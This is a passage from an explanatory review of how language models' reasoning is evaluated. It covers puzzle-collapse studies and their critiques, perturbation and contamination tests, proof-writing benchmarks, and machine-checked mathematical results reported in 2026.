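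Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, overlook this. They tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles, and report that accuracy dropped steeply, often by more than 50%, once the puzzles passed a certain size, which differed by puzzle. They argue that accuracy should decline gradually if a model is following an algorithm, and that a sudden collapse is a sign of pattern matching. But they also give the formula above, which predicts a sudden collapse for a model that follows the algorithm and makes occasional errors. Their results are evidence that newer models still fail on large puzzles, but the steepness of the decline doesn't show how the models were solving the small ones.

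The Apple results contain better evidence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode on, solved the five-disk puzzle nearly every time, which requires getting roughly 99.8% of moves right. At that rate it would have solved the eight-disk puzzle about 60% of the time, but it almost never did. Its error rate per move must therefore have risen with the number of disks, which is a real weakness in the model.

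Randomness in the choice of tokens doesn't explain the collapse either. When the researchers made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable next token, it collapsed at eight disks. With the usual random sampling, it still solved 18.2% of the puzzles at that size.

### Puzzles without a solution

River Crossing has a solution only if the boat holds at least four people or the number of pairs is at most 2*k* − 1, where *k* is the number of people the boat holds. A two-person boat is therefore enough for up to three pairs, and a three-person boat for up to five. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat for all puzzles with more than three pairs, so every puzzle with six or more pairs was impossible, yet they counted the models' answers as failures. A short program could have shown beforehand that the six-pair puzzle was impossible, since there are only 2¹³ = 8,192 ways to place the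 12 people and the boat on the two banks.

The revised paper leaves out the puzzles with six or more pairs. It argues that its main finding still holds because most of the models already failed with three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 crossings. That is a fair reply for the models it tested, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the two-person boat when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave it only solvable puzzles. It also reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. Its worst results came with a three-person boat and four or five pairs.

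The puzzle with 100 pairs is easier than it sounds because it takes little planning. Two pairs cross together, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across, which takes 197 crossings. Every crossing is legal because no actor ever leaves their agent. Gemini's success shows that it can carry out a simple routine accurately for a long time. The same model failed on eight disks, which take 255 moves, so the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty when comparing different puzzles.

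Lawsen found another mismatch in Blocks World. The prompt required the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than a solution of any length, but the simulator accepted either. A model that followed the instruction may have used its tokens on a harder problem than the one it was scored on. The November version of the paper prints the prompt without the word "minimum".

### Knowing a method and carrying it out

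Lawsen also asked models to write a function in the programming language Lua that would print the moves for 15 disks, instead of listing the moves themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy" in fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no exact figures and says there were too few trials for a strong statistical result.

Shojaee and colleagues object that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one would show little about reasoning. The function still shows that the models could produce a correct method, so they didn't fail for lack of one. They might not be able to work out a method for an unfamiliar puzzle, or to carry out the steps themselves without running code.

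The experiment with the supplied algorithm was meant to test whether the models could carry it out. For the Tower of Hanoi, the prompt contained the standard recursive procedure. It moves all but the largest disk out of the way, moves the largest disk, then moves the others on top of it. The models' performance still collapsed at the same puzzle size, which is good evidence that they have trouble executing the procedure. After critics suggested that this procedure was too familiar to help, the researchers repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping. But the algorithm they supplied for that puzzle tries every legal move and backs out of dead ends. A model that follows it still has to search for the solution, so this version doesn't separate finding a method from carrying it out.

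In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) supplied the optimal strategy for both puzzles and tested four reasoning models without external tools. The models generally did better when they produced one move per call, seeing only the current position, than when they wrote out the whole solution. In Checker Jumping, however, their mistakes were concentrated at a few positions. With 12 or more checkers of each colour, o4-mini was wrong more than half the time at some of these positions. A majority vote doesn't help in such cases, because most of the votes are for the same wrong move.

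The researchers therefore wrote a harness that had the model look several moves ahead whenever its answers disagreed. With it, o4-mini succeeded in 76% of runs with 13 checkers of each colour, which take 195 moves, and GPT-5.2 in 80% with 17 of each, which take 323. The models in the Apple study already collapsed at four of each colour, or 24 moves. Those models were older, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the harness. But o4-mini failed beyond 11 checkers of each colour when each call covered one isolated move, and it reached 13 with the harness. The size at which a model collapses therefore depends partly on how the tester divides up the work.

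### Long but simple tasks

Malek and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with tasks that people would find tedious rather than difficult. They had models count the words in a paragraph, decide which of four true/false assignments makes a logical formula true, and plan trips within a budget. The table gives some of the scores.

| Task | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count one word in a short paragraph | 100% | 95% | 100% |
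| Count six words at once in a longer paragraph | 95% | 35% | 30% |
| Evaluate a formula, up to 4 levels deep | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Evaluate a formula, up to 12 levels deep | 35% | 35% | 17% |
| Plan a trip to 5 of 10 cities | 100% | 90% | 34% |
| Plan a trip to 8 of 20 cities | 75% | 5% | 0% |

On the counting and travel tasks, a model gets credit for a problem if at least one of five attempts is right, so scores are higher than they would be with single attempts. If all problems were equally hard, DeepSeek-R1's 35% on counting six words would mean a success rate of about 8% per attempt. Guessing would score 25% on the formulas, and all three models scored close to that at the greatest depth.

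The objections to the Apple study largely don't apply to counting and logic, because the answers are short and a right answer always exists. But the counting and logic scores have other problems. On a related task, choosing the negation of a formula from four options, DeepSeek-R1 scored 15% at depth 4 and between 68% and 82% at depth 12. A model that can negate the deep formulas should not score below chance on the shallow ones, so the most likely explanation is a fault in the test, perhaps in how the program read the answers. DeepSeek-R1 also scored at most 5% when counting a single letter, although it counted single words well. The model receives tokens rather than letters, so this score partly reflects the form of the input.

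The researchers also took 97 well-known puzzles and made each one trivial with a small change. In one original, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all become the same colour. If there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon. OpenAI's o1 solved 86.7% of the originals but only 59.8% of the trivial versions. Its later model o3 solved 87.6% of the originals and 74.2% of the trivial versions. On a subset of 64 puzzles, every model did better on the trivial version when the researchers changed the setting, for example from chameleons to football fans. The models could therefore solve many of the trivial versions but often gave the answer to the original puzzle instead.

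These scores come from models of 2025 or earlier.

### Checks before accepting a reported collapse

The following checks need only the published paper and, for some of them, the models' answers.

- Estimate the tokens in the shortest correct answer, add the reasoning that the prompt asks for, and compare the total with the output limit. Then find out how many failed answers actually reached the limit. In ProLong, for instance, the limit accounts for many of the Qwen models' failures, but probably not for those of GPT-5.5.
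- Look for proof that every item has a solution. A small puzzle can go through an exhaustive search, and a larger one can start from a known solution that the tester then hides.
- Read the failed answers up to the first mistake. An illegal move, an unfinished list and a refusal to continue are different failures, even if all of them score zero.
- Compare the instructions with the marking, and ask what happened to answers in the wrong format. Shojaee and colleagues filtered these out before the analysis, which could raise or lower a score.
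- Check the number of attempts. A score of zero in 25 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11%, and zero in 10 with up to about 26%.
- Work out how quickly the score would fall if the error rate per step stayed the same. Only a faster fall suggests that the steps themselves became harder for the model.
- Note the exact model and harness, and look for a run with another harness. The choice of harness also affects scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles.

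## Telling deduction from recall

A model can get a problem right by deducing the answer or by recalling it from training, and its score is the same either way. Recall is possible when the training data contain test problems or close copies of them, which researchers call contamination. Most developers don't publish their training data, so testers usually look for recall by changing the problems.

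A perturbation test changes the wording, names, numbers or content of a problem but keeps its logical structure. A system that deduces the answer should score the same on the changed problems, because the conclusion follows in the same way, while one that recalls the answer should do worse. The table shows four versions of one problem.

| Version | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday. How many kiwis does he have? | 190 |
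| New names and numbers | Hana picks 31 plums on Monday and 40 on Tuesday. On Wednesday she picks twice as many as on Monday. How many plums does she have? | 133 |
| Irrelevant clause | The original, except that five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. | 190 |
| Content against common belief | The original, with the premise that every kiwi is a glass object. How many glass objects does Oliver have? | 190 |

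Some of these changes are more than superficial. With the irrelevant clause, the solver must also notice that size doesn't matter. The last version needs an extra inference, from kiwis to glass objects, so it should be compared with a version in which every kiwi is a fruit and the question is about fruits. If a model does worse with glass than with fruit, the content is the likely cause.

The altered chameleon puzzle from Malek and colleagues instead keeps the familiar wording and changes the logic, so a model that relies on recall will give the original answer.

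### New names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned each of 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of school mathematics problems, into a template. A program filled in new names and numbers to produce 50 new versions of the 100-question test. The researchers gave these to 25 models, with eight worked examples in each prompt. They also made a set of questions with irrelevant clauses. The table gives some of the scores, and those for the new versions are averages.

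| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing the names and numbers in the problems had almost no effect on GPT-4o's accuracy and slightly improved o1-mini's. Several smaller models lost more accuracy, which Mirzadeh and colleagues took as a possible sign of contamination. Changing only the names reduced accuracy less than changing the numbers.

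Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov replied in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025) that several of these findings are not statistically significant. Gemma2-9b-it's score of 87% on the 100 original questions has a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 94%. The model's average on the new versions is just below that interval, and Phi-3-mini's average is within the interval for its own original score.

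Chance can also explain the differences between the 50 versions. Gemma2-9b's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart, which Mirzadeh and colleagues considered a sign of fragile reasoning. But a model with a 79% chance of answering each question correctly would typically have a gap of about 18 points between its best and worst scores on 50 such tests.

Arithmetic slips may also account for part of the drop. Gemma2-9b-it got 98.9% of its written equations right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions, where the numbers were slightly larger. If a problem takes four equations, this difference alone lowers accuracy by about two points.

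In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but reject those assumptions. They argue that a system that understands a question should answer every renamed version of it in the same way, so the important measure is how many individual answers change. Gemma2-9b failed some renamed questions after solving the originals.

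This is a good reason to compare each question with its own variant. Suppose a model solves *b* questions only in the original form and *c* only in the changed form. The drop is unlikely to be chance if

(*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

is greater than about 2. An eight-point drop on 100 questions passes this test if the model loses 10 questions and gains 2, which gives 2.3. It fails if the model loses 20 and gains 12, which gives 1.4. In the second case the model is erratic, but there is little evidence that it does better on the originals.

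### Irrelevant clauses

The drops caused by irrelevant clauses are too large to be noise. In the kiwi problem, o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that models often turned such clauses into calculations, for example by multiplying whenever a problem mentioned a discount. Some models did no better when the prompt contained eight worked solutions to the same question without the clause.

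The researchers suggest that the models were matching each problem to similar ones in their training data, where every number was needed. However, a solver who can deduce might also assume that a school problem contains no irrelevant information.

Some of the clauses are also ambiguous. One problem asks how much more a purchase of loaves costs than a purchase of muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The official answer ignores the donations, but a reader might reasonably subtract them. The study has no scores from people, which would show how often people read the clauses this way. Its results are good evidence that 2024 models were easy to distract, but weaker evidence that they relied on recall.

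### The "Alice in Wonderland" problems

Testing a model many times on each variant of a problem helps separate occasional slips from a real dependence on the problem's surface details. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) did this with the riddle "Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" The answer is *M* + 1, because Alice is his sister too.

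The researchers made four versions with different numbers, none above seven, and ran each at least 30 times per prompt and model. GPT-4o was right 59% of the time on average, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other models stayed below 40%, and several never gave a correct answer. In 60 attempts at each version, GPT-4 solved one nearly every time and another almost never. The standard error for 60 attempts is at most 6.5 percentage points, so chance can't explain this difference.

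A control question kept the description of the family but asked for the total number of girls. The answer is again *M* + 1, and the models did well on every version, so they could read the numbers, count Alice as a girl and add one. Their difficulty was in combining these steps to answer a question about the brother.

A sound deduction works whether Alice has three sisters or four, so the models were not reliably applying a general procedure. This doesn't mean that they remembered particular numbers, because if a model is almost as likely to answer *M* as *M* + 1, a small change in the text may be enough to change its answer.

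Nezhurina and colleagues have more direct evidence of contamination. They published the riddle in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June, solved nearly all versions of it but did badly on a similar unpublished riddle that included both Alice and Bob. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the published riddle, and it showed the same pattern. Contamination could therefore explain Claude's scores, but the riddle had been public for only a short time, and the researchers could not inspect Claude's training data.

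Reasoning models did better, but the accuracy of many still depended on the numbers in the problem. On a version about male and female friends, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 58.8% and o1-mini 52.9%, although they scored 97.3% and 90.0% on MATH-500, a set of much harder mathematics problems. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 94.3% on MATH-500 but only 0.3% on the friends problem. It may have failed so consistently because it misread the problem the same way each time.

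OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-preview averaged above 70% on the friends problem and two harder ones, with little variation between versions. Nezhurina and colleagues say that contamination could explain this too. That is possible, but if any success can be attributed to contamination while failures are always blamed on poor reasoning, no score could be evidence that a model can reason. Riddles written after a model's release avoid this problem. The researchers acknowledge that their riddles are not diverse enough.

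### Changed rules and unbelievable premises

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed the conditions of 11 tasks while keeping the general procedure the same. One task was adding two-digit numbers in a base other than 10. In base 10, 35 + 47 = 82. In base 9, each column carries at nine instead of ten, so 5 + 7 gives 3 with 1 carried, and the sum is 83.

GPT-4, working step by step, got 98.2% of sums right in base 10 but only 38.6% in base 9. It had mostly understood the instruction to use base 9, because it could name the next number in that base 90% of the time. It also did better in base 16 (74.0%) than in base 9, although base 16 needs six digits beyond the usual ten. Base 16 is common in computing and base 9 is rare, so familiarity seems to have mattered more than difficulty, as we would expect if the model was relying on recall.

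But recall can't be the whole explanation. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose to 88.4%. In base 8 it reached 99.9%, the same as in base 10. The examples used different sums from the test, so GPT-4 must have applied the method to new numbers. Models that did well on the ordinary tasks also tended to do well on the altered versions, and Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist.

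The researchers also rewrote the premises of 81 deduction problems to contradict common sense. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 82.7%, or 13 more wrong answers, and GPT-3.5's fell from 65.4% to 42.0%. A separate analysis of the original problems found that models were more often right when the premises were true in the real world, and when the conclusion's real-world truth matched the correct answer. Their answers depended partly on whether the conclusion was believable, not only on whether it followed from the premises.

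People also tend to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions and reject valid ones with unbelievable conclusions. Song and colleagues include this "content effect" among the biases that models share with people, citing Lampinen and colleagues (2024). If a content effect showed that a system can't deduce, it would show the same about people. Wu and colleagues expect that people would do well on the changed tasks given enough time, but they give no human scores.

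Models don't always make the same errors as people, though. Psychologists have long used short deduction problems to study human errors. In the best-known one, Wason's selection task, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People have to choose which cards to turn over to check that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is A and 7, but many people choose A and 4. People do much better when the task has the same logic but involves checking who is old enough to drink.

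In *Evaluating the Deductive Competence of Large Language Models*, Seals and Shalin (2024) gave several models a classic type of deduction problem. The models did poorly on its usual form. Changing the content and presentation affected their scores but didn't improve them overall, and the effects differed from those in people. A model affected by content may therefore still have some ability to deduce, but the effect doesn't show that it reasons as people do.

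### Chains of thought outside the training data

Testers can control contamination completely if they write all the training data themselves. Researchers at Arizona State University did this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025). They trained small models on strings of letters and two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. APPLE becomes NCCYR after the first operation and CCYRN after the second. The model writes the intermediate string as its chain of thought.

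The models got every string right on combinations of operations that were in the training data. The researchers then trained models on three of the four possible pairs and tested them on the fourth, moving the first letter to the end twice. The models had seen this operation as both a first and a second step, and they got the intermediate strings right, but their final answers were wrong and only 0.01% of their full answers were correct. In another experiment, models trained on one order of the two operations were tested on the opposite order. They got every final answer right because the two orders give the same result, but every intermediate string was wrong. The models also failed on strings of three or five letters after training on strings of four.

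Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning depends on how close a problem is to the training data. They support this with a bound on the average error, or loss, on test problems:

*R*(test) ≤ *R̂*(train) + 2*B*Δ + *B*√(log(1/δ) / 2*n*)

Here *R̂*(train) is the average loss on the training examples, *B* the largest possible loss, *n* the number of examples and δ the permitted probability that the bound fails. Δ measures how much the distributions of training and test problems differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap.

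The bound guarantees a small loss if Δ is small, but it doesn't imply failure if Δ is large. Once Δ reaches 0.5, the right-hand side is at least *B*, which the loss can't exceed anyway. A pair of operations that never occurs in training gives Δ = 1, where the bound is uninformative, so only the experiment supports the most striking result.

Small models trained only on letter strings may not be representative of large ones. Training on three pairs of operations does little to push a model toward a general way of combining steps, whereas large models are trained on many kinds of procedure. Zhao and colleagues found similar trends when they trained models with up to 3 billion parameters from scratch and when they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B on the letter tasks. These results address part of the concern, but the fine-tuning was also narrow, and the study did not include the largest reasoning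 models.

Some small models do succeed beyond their training data. RuleTaker's model could handle five-step proofs after training on proofs of up to three steps. In the letter task, the models quickly learned the missing combination when examples of it replaced about 15 in every 100,000 training examples. The failure therefore seems to depend heavily on which examples the training includes.

### What size and pattern of drop would show recall

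Suppose a model can deduce the answers to a share *d* of the problems, even when their surface details change, and recalls the answers to a share *m* of the rest. It scores *d* + (1 − *d*)*m* on the original problems and *d* on the changed ones. The drop, (1 − *d*)*m*, is the part of the original score that came from recall.

The drop in a model's score on changed problems estimates its reliance on recall only if those problems are equally difficult and the model understands the change. Otherwise the drop also includes the effect of the added difficulty. GPT-4o's drop in GSM-Symbolic is 0.1 points. GPT-4's drop in base-9 arithmetic is about 60 points without worked examples, but only 11.5 with 16 examples. Most of the 60-point drop therefore came from a weakness that a few examples could fix. If a model depended entirely on recall, its score on truly new variants would fall to the level of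 guessing.

The pattern of errors is often more informative than the size of the drop. These patterns are evidence of recall:

- The model's wrong answer to the changed problem is the right answer to the original.
- Its accuracy depends on how common a variant is, even when the common variant is harder.
- It solves published versions but fails on equally difficult ones written after its release.

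If errors increase equally in the original and changed problems as the number of steps or the size of the numbers grows, the model is more likely to be making mistakes in carrying out a method. Shortcuts learned in training can also produce errors that look like recall, even if the model has never seen the problem.

None of the perturbation studies above tested a model released in 2026, so their scores shouldn't be used to describe current models. ProLong gives indirect evidence about current models. Its problems have no familiar content to recall, so the 2026 models that did well on its short proofs must have applied rules to new facts. For the same reason, ProLong can't show whether familiar wording would mislead these models, as it misled o3 on the trivial versions of well-known puzzles.

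## Judging complete proofs, from logic exercises to research mathematics

Most of the tests described so far check only a short answer, which a model can get right by guessing or by bad reasoning. A written proof is much better evidence of reasoning, because a model is unlikely to write twenty correct lines by luck, and a marker can find the exact line where a bad proof fails.

The best evidence of this kind comes from mathematics. In 2026, language models produced proofs of statements that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades, and software has checked some of these proofs step by step.

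### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language in which a person or a model can write a mathematical statement together with its proof. The example about Mira and the clinic's register looks like this:

```
variable (Person : Type) (mira : Person)
variable (Nurse Badge Opens Signs : Person → Prop)

theorem mira_signs
    (h1 : Nurse mira)
    (h2 : ∀ x, Nurse x → Badge x)
    (h3 : ∀ x, Badge x → Opens x)
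    (h4 : ∀ x, Opens x → Signs x) :
    Signs mira :=
  h4 mira (h3 mira (h2 mira h1))
```

Everything before ":=" states the four premises, h1 to h4, and the conclusion that Mira must sign. The last line is the proof, which reads from the inside out. Applying h2 to Mira and h1 proves that she has a badge. Applying h3 to that result proves that she can open the store room, and h4 then gives the conclusion. If a model skipped h3 and wrote `h4 mira (h2 mira h1)`, Lean would reject the proof, because h4 requires proof that Mira can open the room and h2 proves only that she has a badge.

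A small part of Lean, called the kernel, makes the final check. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in every version, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

Lean checks only that the code proves the statement in the file. Someone still has to confirm that this statement correctly expresses the intended problem. An author can also leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of a proof, so readers look for that word. Quartz (2026) reports that the word does not appear in the Lean proofs of ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026.

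Translating a proof into Lean can take far more work than writing it in prose. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture. According to Epoch AI, the proof took 18 pages in prose, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it also had to cover a deep result that the proof relied on.

### Short proofs in an unfamiliar language

Lean is a poor test of general reasoning because a model needs a lot of practice with the language and a good knowledge of mathematics. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, therefore used a much simpler proof language that can be described within the prompt. Their test, ProofGrid, has 15 tasks in which models write proofs, check them, or restore missing parts. They tested 24 models released since late 2024.

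One task consists of 400 problems built from letters and the words "and", "or", "not", "if–then" and "if and only if". Three-quarters of the problems use at most three letters, which allow at most 2³ = 8 combinations of true and false. Across problems, the shortest correct proof by any model had a median length of 19 lines.

The researchers marked each proof with two checkers. The strict one applied every rule of the language. The lenient one first repaired small mistakes, such as a missing bracket or a confusion between the two halves of an "and" statement, but still rejected conclusions that didn't follow. The table gives some of the scores.

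| Model | Strict checker | Lenient checker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 94% |
| o3 | 53% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 30% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 21% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 15% |

The repairs raised scores by 19 points on average. They helped GPT-4o least because its proofs usually had deeper faults, and they helped the best models little because those models made few mistakes. In one problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a correct strategy in English but split a long "and" statement in the wrong place, even though the prompt explained how to group its parts.

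Arkoudas and Batzoglou conclude that models are better at planning a proof than at carrying it out. The scores support this, but the checker evaluates only the proof, not the plan. Some plans were also wrong. When asked to prove "A and C", GPT-5 treated A as a minor step, although proving A was the hard part.

The researchers sorted the failures that remained after the repairs by the first error in each proof:

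- The checker couldn't read the text as a proof.
- The model applied a rule to a statement that it had neither proved nor assumed.
- The statements had the wrong form for the rule. Grok-4, for example, tried to use "if B then A" and "not B" in a rule that needs "not A".
- An assumption wasn't a formula.
- The proof reached a different conclusion from the required one.
- It referred to something that the model had never defined.

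Stronger models more often made a mistake of logic first, while weaker models had more trouble with syntax. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with no syntax errors in this group. But at 99% accuracy it failed on only about four problems, and the researchers warn that such numbers are too small for a detailed analysis. The mistakes that the lenient checker repaired don't show a steady shift from syntax to logic. For GPT-5, it repaired 72 syntax errors and 274 errors in the use of the rules, compared with 71 syntax errors and 8 rule errors for the later GPT-5.2.

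High scores on these short proofs don't carry over to all of ProofGrid. On a harder set of proofs, o3 scored 22% and o4-mini 6%, and no model solved the most difficult tasks. Models also often wrote faulty steps that they rejected when shown them in isolation. The full study appeared in April 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, and had not been peer reviewed.

### From competition problems to open problems

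At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, an OpenAI model solved five of the six problems. It scored 35 out of 42 points, just enough for a gold medal, and Scientific American reports that 26 of the 630 competitors did better. A Google DeepMind system got the same score. Olympiad solutions are complete proofs, but the people who set the problems already know how to solve them.

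FrontierMath, a collection of expert-level problems from Epoch AI, grades final answers, not the reasoning behind them. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems in Tier 4, the hardest level. Epoch AI's *AI in math* also places Astra first on mathematics benchmarks. The Tier 4 score is strong evidence that Astra can solve very hard problems, but it doesn't measure how often Astra's arguments would pass as proofs.

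Anyone judging a solution to an open problem must also check that it is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found existing papers that the keeper of the problem list didn't know about, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts.

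The table separates the kinds of evidence behind the main results.

| Result | Checked by machine | Checked by people outside the company | Unchecked, or known only from the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad, 2025 | Nothing | The written solutions | How the model worked |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, September 2026 | Final answers | Not the reasoning | Whether the reasoning was sound |
| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | A Lean proof | Its relation to the written paper, which it doesn't match | The running time |
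| 722 manuscripts, October 2026 | Lean proofs of about 42% of the main results | Some individual manuscripts | Most of the other results, and the computation used |
| Yang–Mills existence, October 2026 | A Lean proof | Whether it proves the right statement | The 1,147-page written proof |
| Riemann Hypothesis, November 2026 | A Lean proof, with several checkers | Whether it proves the right statement | How Claude and its user divided the work |

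#### The October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results. An unreleased model had produced them after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking on average. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 groups and special cases for another 27%. Even if all the claimed full solutions are correct, the model fully solved only about 6% of the problems it received.

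Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error, which ruined an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. It had also repaired 14 others. OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but other accounts credit outside experts.

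Outside checking has been slow. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and thought seven were relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. In late November, the share of manuscripts with Lean proofs was still 42%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The manuscripts with Lean proofs are therefore good evidence of deduction, but the others can't yet be used to estimate how often the model's proofs are sound.

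#### The Millennium problems

OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, shows why the statement and the paper need separate checks. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. Hansen nevertheless thinks the Lean proof solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

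Experts have since confirmed the formal statements of two other results. OpenAI asked five physicists to assess its proof that Yang–Mills theory exists mathematically, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied. They had checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, addressed the right problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* adds that they don't claim to fully understand the written proof, which remains unpublished. The result covers only the first half of the official problem.

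On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, in 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Mathlib Initiative, which uses Lean to formalise mathematics, and the organisation that develops Lean certified both the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude supplied key steps that he says he doesn't yet fully understand, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

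These results are very hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can't deduce at all. They are weaker evidence of what a model can do unaided, because the Riemann proof depended on a person's guidance and the Navier–Stokes proof depended on a large group of cooperating agents. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports, citing Scientific American, that nearly all the October results came from one agent and one prompt.

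### Why simple chains can still defeat a model

The eight models in ProLong did badly on long chains of simple rules only months before these proofs appeared. The contrast may be partly because the mathematical results come from newer models. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the same model on both kinds of problem. Researchers have tested some of the several other possible explanations on puzzles, but hardly any on research mathematics.

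**Repeated attempts and selective reporting.** If each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of success, 300 independent attempts will include at least one success 95% of the time, and the proof checker Lean can identify it. Lean can't do this for yes-or-no answers, which contain no proof to check. Companies also choose which problems to report, whereas a deduction test counts every failure. Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI's August announcement gave the cost of its ten successes, under $2,000 each, but not the number of failures.

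In the Apple puzzle study, extra attempts didn't help on the largest puzzles, even though one success would have been enough. Repetition helps little when the chance of success per attempt is close to zero. No comparable test exists for the research results. The October model may have tried many arguments within its three hours, but Lean can't have been used to select the results that still have no Lean proof.

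ProLong's models had no tools. In Lawsen's few trials on the Tower of Hanoi, models that couldn't list the moves could write a program that did. No one has yet tested how much tools contributed to the mathematical results.

A proof checker may also help by catching mistakes before the model builds on them. A million-line Lean proof contains far more steps than any proof in ProLong, and most of them are routine, but the model can repair a faulty step when the checker reports it. In ProLong, an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. The evidence from puzzles is mixed. Pushkin and Abbé's harness let models solve larger puzzles, but the models that Su and colleagues tested did worse with a tool that blocked illegal moves.

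The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's result on soficity, a problem in group theory, followed two recent papers by human mathematicians, although one expert called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". The models had useful earlier work to start from in both cases, but this doesn't show that they were merely recalling a solution.

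ProofGrid is an indirect test, because its problems have no mathematical content. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 99.5% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination but was in the bottom half of the models on ProofGrid. The two results aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI announced the examination score for a model with a Python interpreter. Familiarity can't explain how Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 93% of the short proofs correctly in a language it had never seen. It is too early to say for the Riemann Hypothesis. The mathematician Terence Tao expected a proof to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, and mathematicians are still working out how Alpöge's proof works.

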